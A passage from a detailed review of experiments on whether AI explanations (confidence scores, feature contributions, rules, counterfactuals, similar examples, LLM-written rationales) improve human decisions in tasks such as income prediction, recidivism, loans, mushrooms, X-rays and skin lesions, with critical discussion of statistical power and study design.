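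The confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust, but they did not make final decisions more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, while the model was right 75% of the time. Participants were also less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, because the cases that were hard for the model were hard for them too. For example, a participant who rightly distrusts a prediction with a 55% chance of being correct gains nothing by using her own answer if it has a 52% chance. Zhang and colleagues also withheld marital status from the model in half of the conditions and told those participants that they had information the model lacked. This had no clear effect on how much they relied on the model.

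In the second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart of SHAP values instead of a confidence score. They adopted the model's answer about as often as people who saw only the prediction (p = 0.66), and at a similar rate whether or not the model was confident. Their final decisions were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less accurate.

Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because participants checked whether the longest bar made sense instead of adding up the bars to see how close a case was. In two low-confidence examples that the paper reproduces, the longest bar was for marital status, which is a sensible predictor of income and would often have the longest bar in confident predictions too. Someone who reads the chart this way would find it equally reassuring whether or not the model was confident.

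This null result is weak evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues recruited the nine people separately and compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to see an explanation or a confidence score. With nine people per group, the comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.4 standard deviations, which is enough to lift an average participant above nine in ten of the others. Wang and Yin had about 17 times as many people per group in their recidivism experiment. Everyone, including the control group, also learned from the column of frequencies roughly how each attribute relates to income, so the bars had less to add.

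Later experiments make the result more credible than its sample size alone would. In Cau and Spano's experiment on loans, feature-based explanations did not make people more accurate than other kinds of AI assistance did. They also report that Chen, Liao and colleagues, who again studied income prediction, found that feature-based explanations tended to increase over-reliance when the AI was wrong. The loan experiment also supports the finding about confidence, since people relied more on predictions in which the AI was highly confident and found those decisions less mentally demanding.

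In an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan, explanations did help people tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. The explanations made participants accept more of the model's predictions, whether right or wrong. This was enough to raise accuracy because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the model was right 87% of the time, while people on their own were right only 51% of the time.

### Rules

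In a larger experiment in 2021, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues randomly assigned 300 people to six groups of 50. Half judged whether defendants would reoffend and half judged people's incomes. Within each half, one group worked alone, one saw the model's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Each person decided 50 cases, answering once per case and then learning whether the answer was right.

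The explanations were anchors, a kind that Wang and Yin did not test. An anchor is a short rule that almost always fixes the model's prediction, whatever the values of the other features. In the loan example, an applicant who has missed 5 payments and earns 20 thousand might get the rule "if five or more payments were missed, predict default". The model predicts default for anybody with that record who earns less than 64 thousand, so income makes no difference for most applicants with that record. The rule doesn't give signed amounts for the features. The clerk also can't tell from it that a case is close, because it describes conditions under which the prediction stays the same.

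On the income task, where the model was right 84% of the time, people shown a prediction did better than people working alone (p < 0.01), as did people shown a prediction and a rule (p < 0.001). The difference between the two assisted groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). On the recidivism task, the model was right 69% of the time and unaided people 64%. Neither the prediction nor the rule made a measurable difference there. On both tasks, people followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, and the rules did not change how well people told the two apart.

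These data are much better than those Zhang and colleagues had on explanations, but they don't rule out a modest benefit. The standard deviation of individual accuracy on the recidivism task was about 9 percentage points. With 50 people per group, the experiment would reliably detect an improvement of about 5 points but probably miss one of 2 or 3.

Participants may also have paid little attention to the rules. Those who saw a rule did not take measurably longer on each case than those who saw none, although reading and considering a rule should take a few seconds. People did take longer on the income task than on the recidivism task, which Alufaisan and colleagues attribute to the extra facts they had to read. If so, the timings can detect extra reading, and many participants may have skimmed or skipped the rules. In that case, the experiment is better evidence of whether people use explanations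 of this kind than of whether the rules contained anything useful.

Participants in the assisted groups probably relied on the AI more than they realised or wanted to admit. Only 16 of the 135 who described their strategy said they had mainly used or followed it. But each person saw a different random sample of cases, and those whose samples contained more correct AI predictions were themselves considerably more accurate.

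Alufaisan and colleagues noticed that explanations had raised accuracy in experiments that used hotel reviews or pictures of food, but not in those that used income, loans, recidivism or house prices. They suggest that explanations may improve decisions only on highly intuitive material.

### Counterfactuals for judging somebody else's case

Wang and Yin found that feature contributions did better than counterfactuals on the recidivism task. Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai (2023) compared the same two types of explanation in *Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?*. Their 559 online participants each rated 30 defendants from 0 to 10 on the risk that they would commit another crime before trial. One group saw only the defendant's profile, another also saw the model's risk score, and the other four saw the score with an explanation.

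Two of these explanations used SHAP. The complete version listed the features that raised the defendant's risk and those that lowered it, each in order of importance, while the selective version gave only the top feature on each side. Neither showed how large the contributions were, so both gave less information than a bar chart. The other two explanations each showed three counterfactuals from DiCE, a tool that generates several varied ones at a time. Any feature could change in the diverse version, but only age, previous convictions and the seriousness of the charge could change in the selective one.

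If a participant's rating amounts to a probability $f$, and $o$ is 1 when the defendant reoffended and 0 otherwise, the prediction earns

$$1 - (f - o)^2.$$

A rating of 7 earns 0.91 if the person reoffended and 0.51 if they did not. The model averaged 0.80. People who saw its score without an explanation averaged 0.76, as did people who also saw the complete SHAP lists. The selective SHAP and diverse counterfactual groups averaged 0.75, and the selective counterfactual group averaged 0.74. None of the explanations significantly improved people's results compared with seeing the model's score alone.

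Ibrahim and colleagues also express these averages as gains, meaning the share of the gap between unaided people and the model that each group closed. The group shown the score without an explanation had a gain of 0.56, the group shown complete SHAP lists 0.54, and the two groups shown counterfactuals 0.45 and 0.38. These gains imply that unaided people averaged about 0.71, which is worse than the 0.75 they would have averaged by answering 5 for every defendant. Help from the model brought them roughly level with that, and an explanation can add little when its readers have so little skill at the task.

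On the defendants whom the model misclassified, people shown diverse counterfactuals did better than people shown the unexplained score (p < 0.05), and no other explanation achieved this. They were also the only group whose opinions of the model's accuracy tracked its actual accuracy on the cases they saw. But their overall average was no higher, so they presumably did correspondingly worse on the cases that the model got right. That would happen if the counterfactuals made people less inclined to follow the model without helping them recognise its errors. The improvement on misclassified defendants may also be luck, since the chance that at least one of the four explanations would pass such a test is about 19% even if none had any effect.

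An experiment by Lee and Chew on AI assessments of a physical condition also found that both clinicians and lay people relied less on wrong assessments when given counterfactuals than when given feature-based explanations.

Comments from participants suggest why the counterfactuals were not more useful. One ignored them because they "told me how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Others complained about extreme changes, such as very high numbers of convictions. The software had generated the examples at random, with variety as the aim, so they often differed greatly from the real defendant and didn't show whether the prediction was a close call. Another participant did use the counterfactuals to identify close calls, and lowered the rating of anyone near the age at which the model would have called them low-risk. Always showing the nearest counterfactual would give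 people this information more often, but they might not use it, since Wang and Yin found that counterfactuals failed to improve calibrated trust.

### Counterfactuals for choosing what to change

Wachter and colleagues meant counterfactuals mainly for people like the rejected borrower, who needs to decide what to do before applying again. It seems he could learn this directly from a counterfactual.

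In 2025, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos tested this with an invented problem about internships in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants played career counsellors to students whom a model had rejected based on four skills, each rated from zero to five stars. They could enrol a student in up to four courses over three semesters, and each course added one star. Students needed to reapply successfully and soon, because they were running out of money for rent. The model's inputs did not include the rent or when the courses ran.

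Every participant worked with two kinds of explanation in turn. In the main experiment, one was a counterfactual, which gave a set of star ratings that would have been accepted. The other was a feature-importance explanation in the form of "reason codes", which lenders already use to explain credit scores. It listed the three most important skills in order. On some schedules a student could finish the courses named in the counterfactual within two semesters, while on others those courses took three, although a different combination would have taken two.

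The model gave the four skills weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a student falls short by 2.0 points, two courses in the top skill and one in the second would add 2.1, and a counterfactual might list exactly those courses. But if the top skill is taught only in the second and third semesters, this plan takes three semesters. One course in the top skill, two in the second and one in the third also add 2.1, and the student might finish them in two semesters. The counterfactual doesn't show this second plan. The ranked list shows the counsellor which skills to try next, though it doesn't guarantee that the second plan will work.

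Two further experiments compared the ranked list with other displays. One added bars showing how much each skill mattered, and the other showed two counterfactuals side by side. In each cell below, the second figure is for the ranked list in the same experiment. The number of semesters is reported only for plans that succeeded, and can range from 2 to 3.

| Display compared with the ranked list | Successful reapplications | Semesters needed when the schedule fitted | Semesters needed when it conflicted |
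|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (100 people) | 78.5% against 77.2% | 2.00 against 2.08 | 2.90 against 2.47 |
| Ranking with bars (100 people) | 81.0% against 79.2% | 2.09 against 2.06 | 2.62 against 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals (102 people) | 88.1% against 72.3% | 2.00 against 2.01 | 2.95 against 2.36 |

A single counterfactual did not detectably improve success, even though following it exactly would have guaranteed acceptance. When the schedule conflicted with it, the counterfactual had a large negative effect (effect size 0.61, where 0.5 counts as large). About one in ten successful plans took only two semesters when participants had a counterfactual, compared with about half when they had the ranked list. Most participants given the counterfactual copied it, while those given the list mentioned timing more often when describing their choices.

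Two counterfactuals raised the success rate by about 16 percentage points. They also led to faster plans than the ranked list when one of the two suited the schedule (2.13 semesters against 2.34). When neither did, nearly everyone who succeeded took three semesters, so which display is better depends on how much a delay matters. Participants earned 5 cents for a successful two-semester plan and 1 cent for a three-semester plan. If success rates in this case were close to the overall rates, participants would have earned about 2.6 cents per student with the ranked list and about 1.1 cents with two counterfactuals. A student who didn't mind waiting would still prefer two counterfactuals for the higher chance of acceptance.

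The bars added nothing useful to the ranked list and may have done slight harm. Some participants saw that one skill mattered almost twice as much as the next and insisted on that skill, even when it meant a longer wait. The paper calls these bars feature attributions, but they showed the model's general weights, which were the same for every student, so the experiment did not test feature contributions. It also had no group without an explanation, so it can't show how much either display helped.

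In all three experiments, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative to the ranked list. They liked the exact numbers in the counterfactuals and found that these made the choice easier, but the numbers also led them to stop looking for other plans.

The counsellors had relevant information that the model lacked, and the ranked list let them act on it. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' experiment also had a fact that the model lacked, marital status, but it helped them little. It was one more clue for a prediction that the model already made better than they did. The course schedule, by contrast, determined which plans met the student's needs, and participants could read it off the screen without special skill. So people's extra knowledge seems more likely to help when it concerns their aims and circumstances than when they have to weigh it against a statistical prediction.

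### Similar cases

The best results for nearest-neighbour explanations come from *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2022), in which people made decisions about mushrooms with the help of an AI. Outside the laboratory, a mistake in this task could be fatal. One group also saw two kinds of explanation together, one marking what had counted towards the AI's prediction and the other giving examples. This group made better decisions than the group without explanations, and its trust was more appropriate.

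The experiment could not show which of the two kinds of explanation had helped. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, tested them separately in a new experiment with 501 participants. Nearest-neighbour examples generally improved decisions the most. Attribution maps from Grad-CAM, a well-established method that highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, looked less beneficial than their popularity would suggest. The second experiment therefore supports the first, and the examples probably accounted for much of the benefit. However, the same group ran both experiments, and *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust*, an overview of their three mushroom studies, reaches the same favourable conclusion about visual explanations. A replication by other researchers would be more useful than a further study from this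 group.

The benefit also varied between mushrooms. Humer and colleagues found explanations most effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification or believe a right one. If the AI wrongly names an edible species, anyone can see the mismatch when the three most similar pictures show caps of a different shape, but pictures that happen to look like the mushroom will make people more confident in the mistake. The average benefit over a set of mushrooms therefore depends on how often each situation occurs.

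Examples may have done so well here because people can compare shapes and colours without knowing anything about fungi, whereas comparing two borrowers requires some idea of which differences matter. Leichtmann and colleagues expected people who knew more about mushrooms to do better, but found no such effect. This counts somewhat against the view that explanations need domain knowledge to work, though participants may have been able to rely mostly on what they could see.

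If people judge by visible resemblance, their judgments should depend a good deal on which pictures they see. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this on handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that their 98 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Each person saw 36 digits, each with the model's classification and three example images from the class the model had chosen. The model was wrong on half of the digits. Participants rated how correct each classification was, but did not classify the digits themselves.

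One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours. When the model misreads a digit, these tend to be unusual members of the wrong class that happen to look like the digit in question, so they make the mistake look reasonable. The other group saw examples that a new method had picked for being typical. The method first builds a prototype $P_c$ for each class $c$ by taking the median of every pixel across the training images. It then finds regions $M^i$ of the image that matter for recognising the class, and scores each candidate $N$ by how far it departs from the prototype in those regions:

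$$L = \rho \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \rVert_2^2.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that only pixels inside the region count, and $\rho$ is a constant weight. The screen shows the three candidates with the lowest scores.

This formula doesn't include the digit under examination, so the digit affects the ranking only through the class that the model assigned to it. The method therefore shows good examples of the predicted class, although Ford and Keane describe it as a way of selecting neighbours. A participant can see whether the digit looks like these examples.

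People who saw typical examples gave misclassified digits an average correctness rating of 2.49 out of 5, compared with 2.83 for people who saw ordinary neighbours, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. The two groups rated correctly classified digits almost identically, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the typical examples didn't make people more suspicious in general. People who saw typical examples judged 70% of classifications correctly, compared with 65% in the other group, and took about 13 seconds per digit rather than nearly 16. They didn't find the explanations more helpful or trust the system more.

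This is one of the few results in which people became better at recognising errors without rejecting more correct answers. However, no participants saw the classifications without examples, so even ordinary neighbours may have helped or hurt compared with no examples. Half of the classifications were wrong, a much higher rate than a usable system would have, and people who expect errors that often may look harder for them.

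### Several methods on one loan task

Cau and Spano had 288 participants decide on loan applications under six conditions. Two were controls, one without AI and one with an AI but no explanation. In the other four, the AI came with examples, feature-based explanations, rules or counterfactuals. No other experiment here compares as many explanation methods on a single task.

When the AI was right, counterfactuals increased people's reliance on it and reduced the mental effort they reported. This is surprising, because people rated counterfactuals as less understandable. Perhaps a concrete alternative gave them a quick reason to accept the prediction, even if they could not have explained how the model reached it.

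The experiment is too small to reliably detect differences of several percentage points between methods. If the participants were divided evenly, each condition had 48 people and 384 decisions. At an accuracy of around 70%, a comparison between two such groups would reliably detect a gap of about 9 points if all the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same person are not independent, so the gap would probably have to be larger.

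Cau and Spano also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. On loans, they found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people high and low in this trait. In some earlier experiments on nutrition, people high in the trait had performed better or learned more, and Cau and Spano suggest that the difference may fade as tasks become more complex. Both groups said they paid most attention to the facts about the loan, then to the explanation, and least to the AI's prediction and its stated confidence and accuracy. Yet their behaviour clearly changed when the AI stated high confidence. Like the people in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, they seem to have underestimated the AI's influence on them.

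### Which rankings survive a change of task

Confidence scores affected people's reliance on the model in both tasks where the experiments above tested them, income and loans, and Cau and Spano cite a similar result from their own earlier work on stock trading. A designer who wants people to rely on the model more when its confidence is higher can expect this effect to carry over to other tasks, provided the confidence scores are accurate. It is less clear that final decisions will improve, because people would also have to do better than the model on the cases that are hard for it.

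The lack of benefit from feature-based explanations is nearly as consistent. They did not make final decisions about income, recidivism or loans measurably more accurate. This doesn't contradict Wang and Yin, who applied other standards, but it means that passing some of their tests doesn't guarantee better decisions. The evidence against large benefits is stronger than the evidence against small ones. It also covers only tasks in which people read facts from a table, and the mushroom experiments show that explanations as a whole can help more than a prediction alone when people look at pictures.

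The ranking of counterfactuals and feature contributions differs between experiments. Contributions did better in Wang and Yin's recidivism experiment, and counterfactuals did better in the loan experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear difference in overall accuracy on recidivism. Counterfactuals had an advantage there only when the model was wrong, whereas on loans their advantage appeared when the AI was right. A general tendency to follow the model more, or less, could explain either of these results but not both. The experiments also used different counterfactual designs and measures, so the task may not have caused the reversal. Upadhyay and colleagues give clearer evidence of a reversal, because they changed only the course schedule. A single counterfactual was slightly faster than a ranked list under one schedule and much slower under the other.

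Similar cases are no better as a general recommendation. They ranked first in the mushroom task, and in Chen and colleagues' income experiment they improved accuracy when the AI was right, compared with no AI assistance. In Wang and Yin's recidivism experiment, however, feature contributions met more of the standards than nearest neighbours did. The stock-trading result is more worrying. Cau and Spano report that when the AI was confident and wrong, people over-relied on it more with examples than with feature-based explanations or rules. People can check whether two mushrooms look alike, but two episodes in a stock's history may look alike and still end differently. If this explains the difference, examples should help when resemblance is easy to see and a good guide to the answer, and mislead people when it is easy to see but a poor guide.

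## Experiments that vary or supply domain knowledge

Wang and Yin's two tasks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of domain knowledge, but an experiment can give the same task to people with different knowledge. If a forester and an accountant judge the same patches of forest with the same model and explanations, and the explanations help one of them more, the difference can't come from the task.

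Some researchers recruit people who already differ in knowledge, such as radiologists and other doctors. Others teach the task to only some participants. Still others measure perceived expertise by asking participants how well they know each problem, then compare results across those ratings.

Teaching participants about the domain best isolates the effect of knowledge if the researcher decides at random whom to teach, but a short lesson can't give anyone a radiologist's expertise. Recruiting professionals captures real expertise, but they also differ from other participants in other ways. Radiologists have more education than the average crowd worker, probably take a study about X-rays more seriously, and may already use AI at work. Self-ratings of knowledge are easy to collect and can vary from case to case, but people misjudge themselves, and the problems they say they can solve tend to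 be easier.

Even on the same task, experts and novices differ in how accurate they are without help. If a loan clerk is right in 85% of cases on her own and a trainee in 60%, the trainee can improve much more with any kind of help. A smaller gain for the clerk therefore doesn't mean that she understood the explanations less well.

Whichever design they choose, researchers need to compare two gains:

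$$(\text{experts with explanation} - \text{experts without}) - (\text{novices with explanation} - \text{novices without}).$$

With groups of equal size, detecting a 5-point difference between experts' and non-experts' gains requires twice as many people per group as detecting a 5-point gain among experts alone. Few of the experiments below are large enough for this, and some have no group that saw the prediction without an explanation.

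### A lesson about butterflies

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* varied domain knowledge by teaching participants and by recruiting some who already had it. Its participants, 22 computer science students and 22 doctors, worked on three tasks with two possible answers each. The researchers taught only the students to tell male from female monarch butterflies (males have black spots on their hindwings and thinner veins). They taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species. They taught neither group to tell pneumonia from a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, on chest X-rays, relying instead on the doctors' medical training.

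The monarch and viceroy task is a negative control. Both groups have the relevant knowledge, so they should respond alike, and a clear difference would suggest that something else about doctors and students affected their responses. The other two tasks provide a further check because doctors have the relevant knowledge in one and students have it in the other. A habit peculiar to doctors might explain why they behave differently on X-rays, but not why students behave the same way after a lesson about butterflies. This partly makes up for the lack of random assignment, as the researchers gave the butterfly-sex lesson to every student and no doctor.

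In each task, participants classified four images. After each one, they saw an explanation of a model's prediction and rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The explanation highlighted part of the image and gave an "F-score" for how accurately it described the model. Such a score is normally based on how often the simple model behind the explanation agrees with the actual model on many slightly altered versions of the image. Here the researchers invented the scores, making them very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). They also drew the highlights by hand, over either the informative part of the image or an irrelevant part. They told participants that every model was 97% accurate.

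This separates whether an explanation is plausible from whether it shows what the model used, two properties that people easily confuse. A highlight on the black spots of a butterfly's wing is plausible to anyone who has had the lesson, but if the F-score is 0.05, the model may well have used something else. The table shows how much each property raised people's recommendations. An asterisk marks effects that remain significant after correcting for the paper's 36 tests.

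| Group | Plausible highlight, when F-score is high | Plausible highlight, when F-score is low | High F-score, when highlight is plausible | High F-score, when highlight is implausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly sex: untaught doctors | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80* |
| Butterfly sex: taught students | 1.50* | 1.05* | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| X-rays: students | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| X-rays: doctors | 1.81* | 1.11* | 0.82 | 0.11 |

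People who had learned the task, either in medical school or a few minutes earlier, gave much better ratings to models with plausible highlights. On the negative control, both groups behaved like the experts in this table, and the paper found no significant differences between them.

The paper concludes that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant effects is significant, and the students who looked at X-rays barely reacted to anything. A safer conclusion is that lay people ignored plausibility, which they had no way to judge.

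The paper also describes the experts' behaviour as a cognitive bias, which seems only partly right. When the F-score is high and the highlight covers the background, an expert has learned that the model uses an irrelevant cue, so she has good reason to reject the model even if it is 97% accurate. When the F-score is low, the highlight is poor evidence about the model and its plausibility should hardly matter, but a plausible highlight still raised experts' ratings by about 1 to 1.5 points. The doctors do seem to have given F-scores some weight. When the highlight on an X-ray was plausible, a high F-score raised their ratings by 0.82 points, though this narrowly missed the corrected threshold (p = 0.0026).

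The analysis checked the experts' knowledge by keeping only those who had classified all four images correctly. The filter for lay people is puzzling. It supposedly kept only those who got all four wrong, which a guesser would do one time in 16, but the reported averages imply that 20 of the doctors and all 22 students passed it. Perhaps participants could answer that they didn't know. A larger limitation is that recommending a model differs from diagnosing pneumonia, so the experiment doesn't show whether the experts' preference for plausible explanations leads to worse diagnoses.

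### Physicians with and without specialist training

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) examined the diagnoses of 222 physicians, some of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, each with a short patient history and advice that described the findings and gave a diagnosis. On some X-rays, an annotation also marked where the condition was visible. The advice was always correct, and a label attributed it to either an AI or an experienced radiologist. The analysis covers six of the eight cases, because one patient was healthy and had nothing to annotate, and a technical fault removed the annotation from another case.

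Annotations improved the accuracy of non-radiologists by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). The p-values imply standard errors of about 2.8 and 2.2 points, so the difference of 2.25 points between the two gains has a standard error of about 3.5. Radiologists may therefore have gained as much as non-radiologists, or more, although Gaube and colleagues emphasise the benefit to non-radiologists, as their title suggests. Their main statistical model does not estimate the difference between the two gains.

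Radiologists also had less room to improve. In the model's estimates, a typical non-radiologist was 85% accurate with unannotated advice from a human, and a typical radiologist was about 93% accurate. On the hardest case, annotations seemed to help radiologists substantially too, so the benefit of annotations may depend on how much a physician knows relative to the difficulty of the case.

An emergency physician may know what a collapsed lung looks like but have trouble finding it on an X-ray. An annotation could improve her judgement by showing her where to look and letting her check the rest herself. The results don't prove this, because all the advice was correct, so annotations that only made physicians more willing to agree would also have raised accuracy. The non-radiologists did rate annotated advice as slightly better, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale.

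It is also unclear how far the result applies to AI advice. In the statistical model, an annotation multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was labelled as coming from a human but by only about 1.3 when it was labelled as coming from an AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139). The experiment also illustrates the problem with recruited groups. Radiologists reported knowing more about AI than the other physicians did, and participants who reported more knowledge of AI diagnosed more accurately. Gaube and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but they could not adjust for every difference between the groups.

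*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* compared ten lung-cancer specialists with ten other physicians. The tool used SHAP values to explain its predictions about patients' outcomes. With its help, the share of positive cases that physicians identified (sensitivity) rose from 0.68 to 0.83 among specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 among the others. However, the physicians went from having no model to having a model with explanations, so the predictions alone could account for both gains.

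Unlike these two comparisons, Lee and Chew's very small experiment on stroke rehabilitation shows how wrong advice affects experts and novices. Seven therapists and ten lay people judged how well stroke survivors moved, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Everyone used both feature importance for measurements such as joint angles and counterfactuals, which showed how an abnormal movement would have to change to count as normal.

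*Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) reports that people performed better with either counterfactual or feature-importance explanations than alone when the AI was right, and worse when it was wrong. Counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21% compared with feature importance. Therapists lost less accuracy than lay people when the AI was wrong and over-relied on it less, whichever explanation they saw. Yet both groups found feature importance more useful, more trustworthy and less demanding than counterfactuals.

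Each participant served as their own control in the comparison of explanations, which makes that result somewhat stronger than the sample size suggests. The comparison between therapists and lay people used separate groups of seven and ten, so it would reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, and one unusual therapist could change the average considerably. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not have helped the therapists resist wrong advice. They may have resisted it simply because they could see how the patient was moving.

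### Written explanations of skin conditions

A much larger experiment tested explanations written by a language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An image classifier gave the right answer for ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Depending on the group, participants also saw a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the predicted label, or a paragraph from the language model GPT-4V giving reasons for the prediction.

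The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy lay people gained or lost when they saw the AI's help.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every type of explanation made people follow the AI more, and written explanations had the largest effect whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same for a less accurate model, written explanations would still raise average accuracy as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The differences in the last column are not statistically significant, but the extra loss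 from written explanations when the AI was wrong is (p = 0.035).

In one of the misleading cases, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the written explanation was that the two halves of the mole didn't match. A participant could check this against the photograph and find it more or less true, but she didn't know that harmless moles can also be asymmetric. GPT-4V wrote the explanations, but a separate classifier made the predictions, so the explanations justified the predictions without describing how the classifier had reached them.

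Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without help, the physicians' leading diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and AI assistance raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence that medical knowledge protected them.

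This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because most of the physicians' unaided diagnoses were wrong. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis is no less accurate than before, so the physicians' accuracy would have barely fallen even if they had followed the AI every time. A lay person who is right 70% of the time can lose much more accuracy by following bad advice.

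Xu and colleagues recognised that the two tasks were not comparable and recruited 320 medical students to do the physicians' task. They classed participants as deferential if they never gave a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and found more such people among the students (p = 0.037). But this measure mixes deference with lack of skill. Each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, so a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get them all wrong, and count as deferential, about three times in four. Students who knew less dermatology would be classed as deferential more often, even if they paid no more attention to the AI.

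Written explanations may have helped physicians recognise when they were likely to be right. Among physicians who read them, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well (a correlation of 0.49, against 0.08 without AI). Among lay people, written explanations weakened this relationship when the AI was wrong. But the explanations didn't make physicians more accurate than the bare prediction did. Physicians gained 17.7 points with written explanations and 25.8 with the bare prediction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

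Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that step-by-step explanations from a language model did make physicians' diagnoses more accurate, by 7.2% compared with the model's output alone (p = 0.040). A list of alternative diagnoses worked less well. Perhaps physicians benefit when they can follow the reasoning to a diagnosis and find the faulty step, whereas a short justification for a diagnosis from a skin photograph gives them little to check.

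### Problems that people say they can or cannot solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used perceived expertise. They recruited high-school graduates and showed each of them eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and lost 25 cents of their bonus for each mistake.

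The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning trace (the text it produces before answering), a summary of that trace, a one-sided explanation that argued for the answer, or a two-sided explanation that argued for and against it.

The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, but it also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. The two-sided explanation raised acceptance of correct answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write in the introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased it, but in their results false trust was highest (47.3%) among people who saw no explanation.

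Before seeing the AI's answer to a problem, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve it. The percentage of correct judgements varied considerably with what they said:

| Display | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0 | 47.4 | 46.7 |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6 | 61.7 | 58.9 |
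| Summary of the trace | 79.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9 | 61.0 | 51.2 |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5 | 64.0 | 56.7 |

Every kind of explanation was associated with better judgements, by 4.5 to 12.2 points, on problems that people could not solve, but none was on problems they knew. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from Wang and Yin's forest experiment, in which explanations helped people little on an unfamiliar task.

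The content of the explanations may account for the contrast. A chart of feature contributions shows how much a hillside's elevation affected a model's prediction, but not whether spruce grows at that elevation. An explanation of an integral contains mathematics, so someone who could not have solved it may still follow a few of the steps or notice that one makes no sense. Palod and colleagues chose high-school graduates because people with no background in the subjects would have found every explanation equally hard to follow.

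The numbers in this table are imprecise, however, and Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Each condition produced at most 200 judgements. If about half of them concerned problems that people could not solve, the uncertainty in a comparison between two conditions would be at least 7 points, so even the largest gain on those problems is suggestive at best. The first column is less precise still, because 61.5% and 76.9% match 8/13 and 10/13, so each may come from as few as 13 judgements.

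The procedure also differed between the columns. People who said they knew the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's, while the others saw the AI's answer straight away. Committing to an answer may itself change how people treat advice. The problems in the first column were presumably easier, too. Because the people, problems and procedure all differed, perceived expertise is only one possible reason for the pattern.

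### Whether explanations can supply the missing knowledge

If an explanation contains knowledge about the task, people might learn from it and need less help later. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 628 online participants, who had to choose the best of seven types of exercise for a fictional person. One such person, Natalie, is 62 and retired, isn't very active, likes indoor and group activities, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible.

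Participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 more with whatever help their group received, and then for another five without help. Their scores on the last five, adjusted for their scores on the first five, measured what they had learned. The AI was right in ten of the 14 middle cases.

An ordinary explanation listed everything in favour of the AI's choice. For Natalie, participants read that pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. Most of this is also true of resistance training, so a participant who would have chosen that learns little about why it was a mistake. A contrastive explanation compares the AI's choice with another answer, without changing the case as a counterfactual does. In this version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

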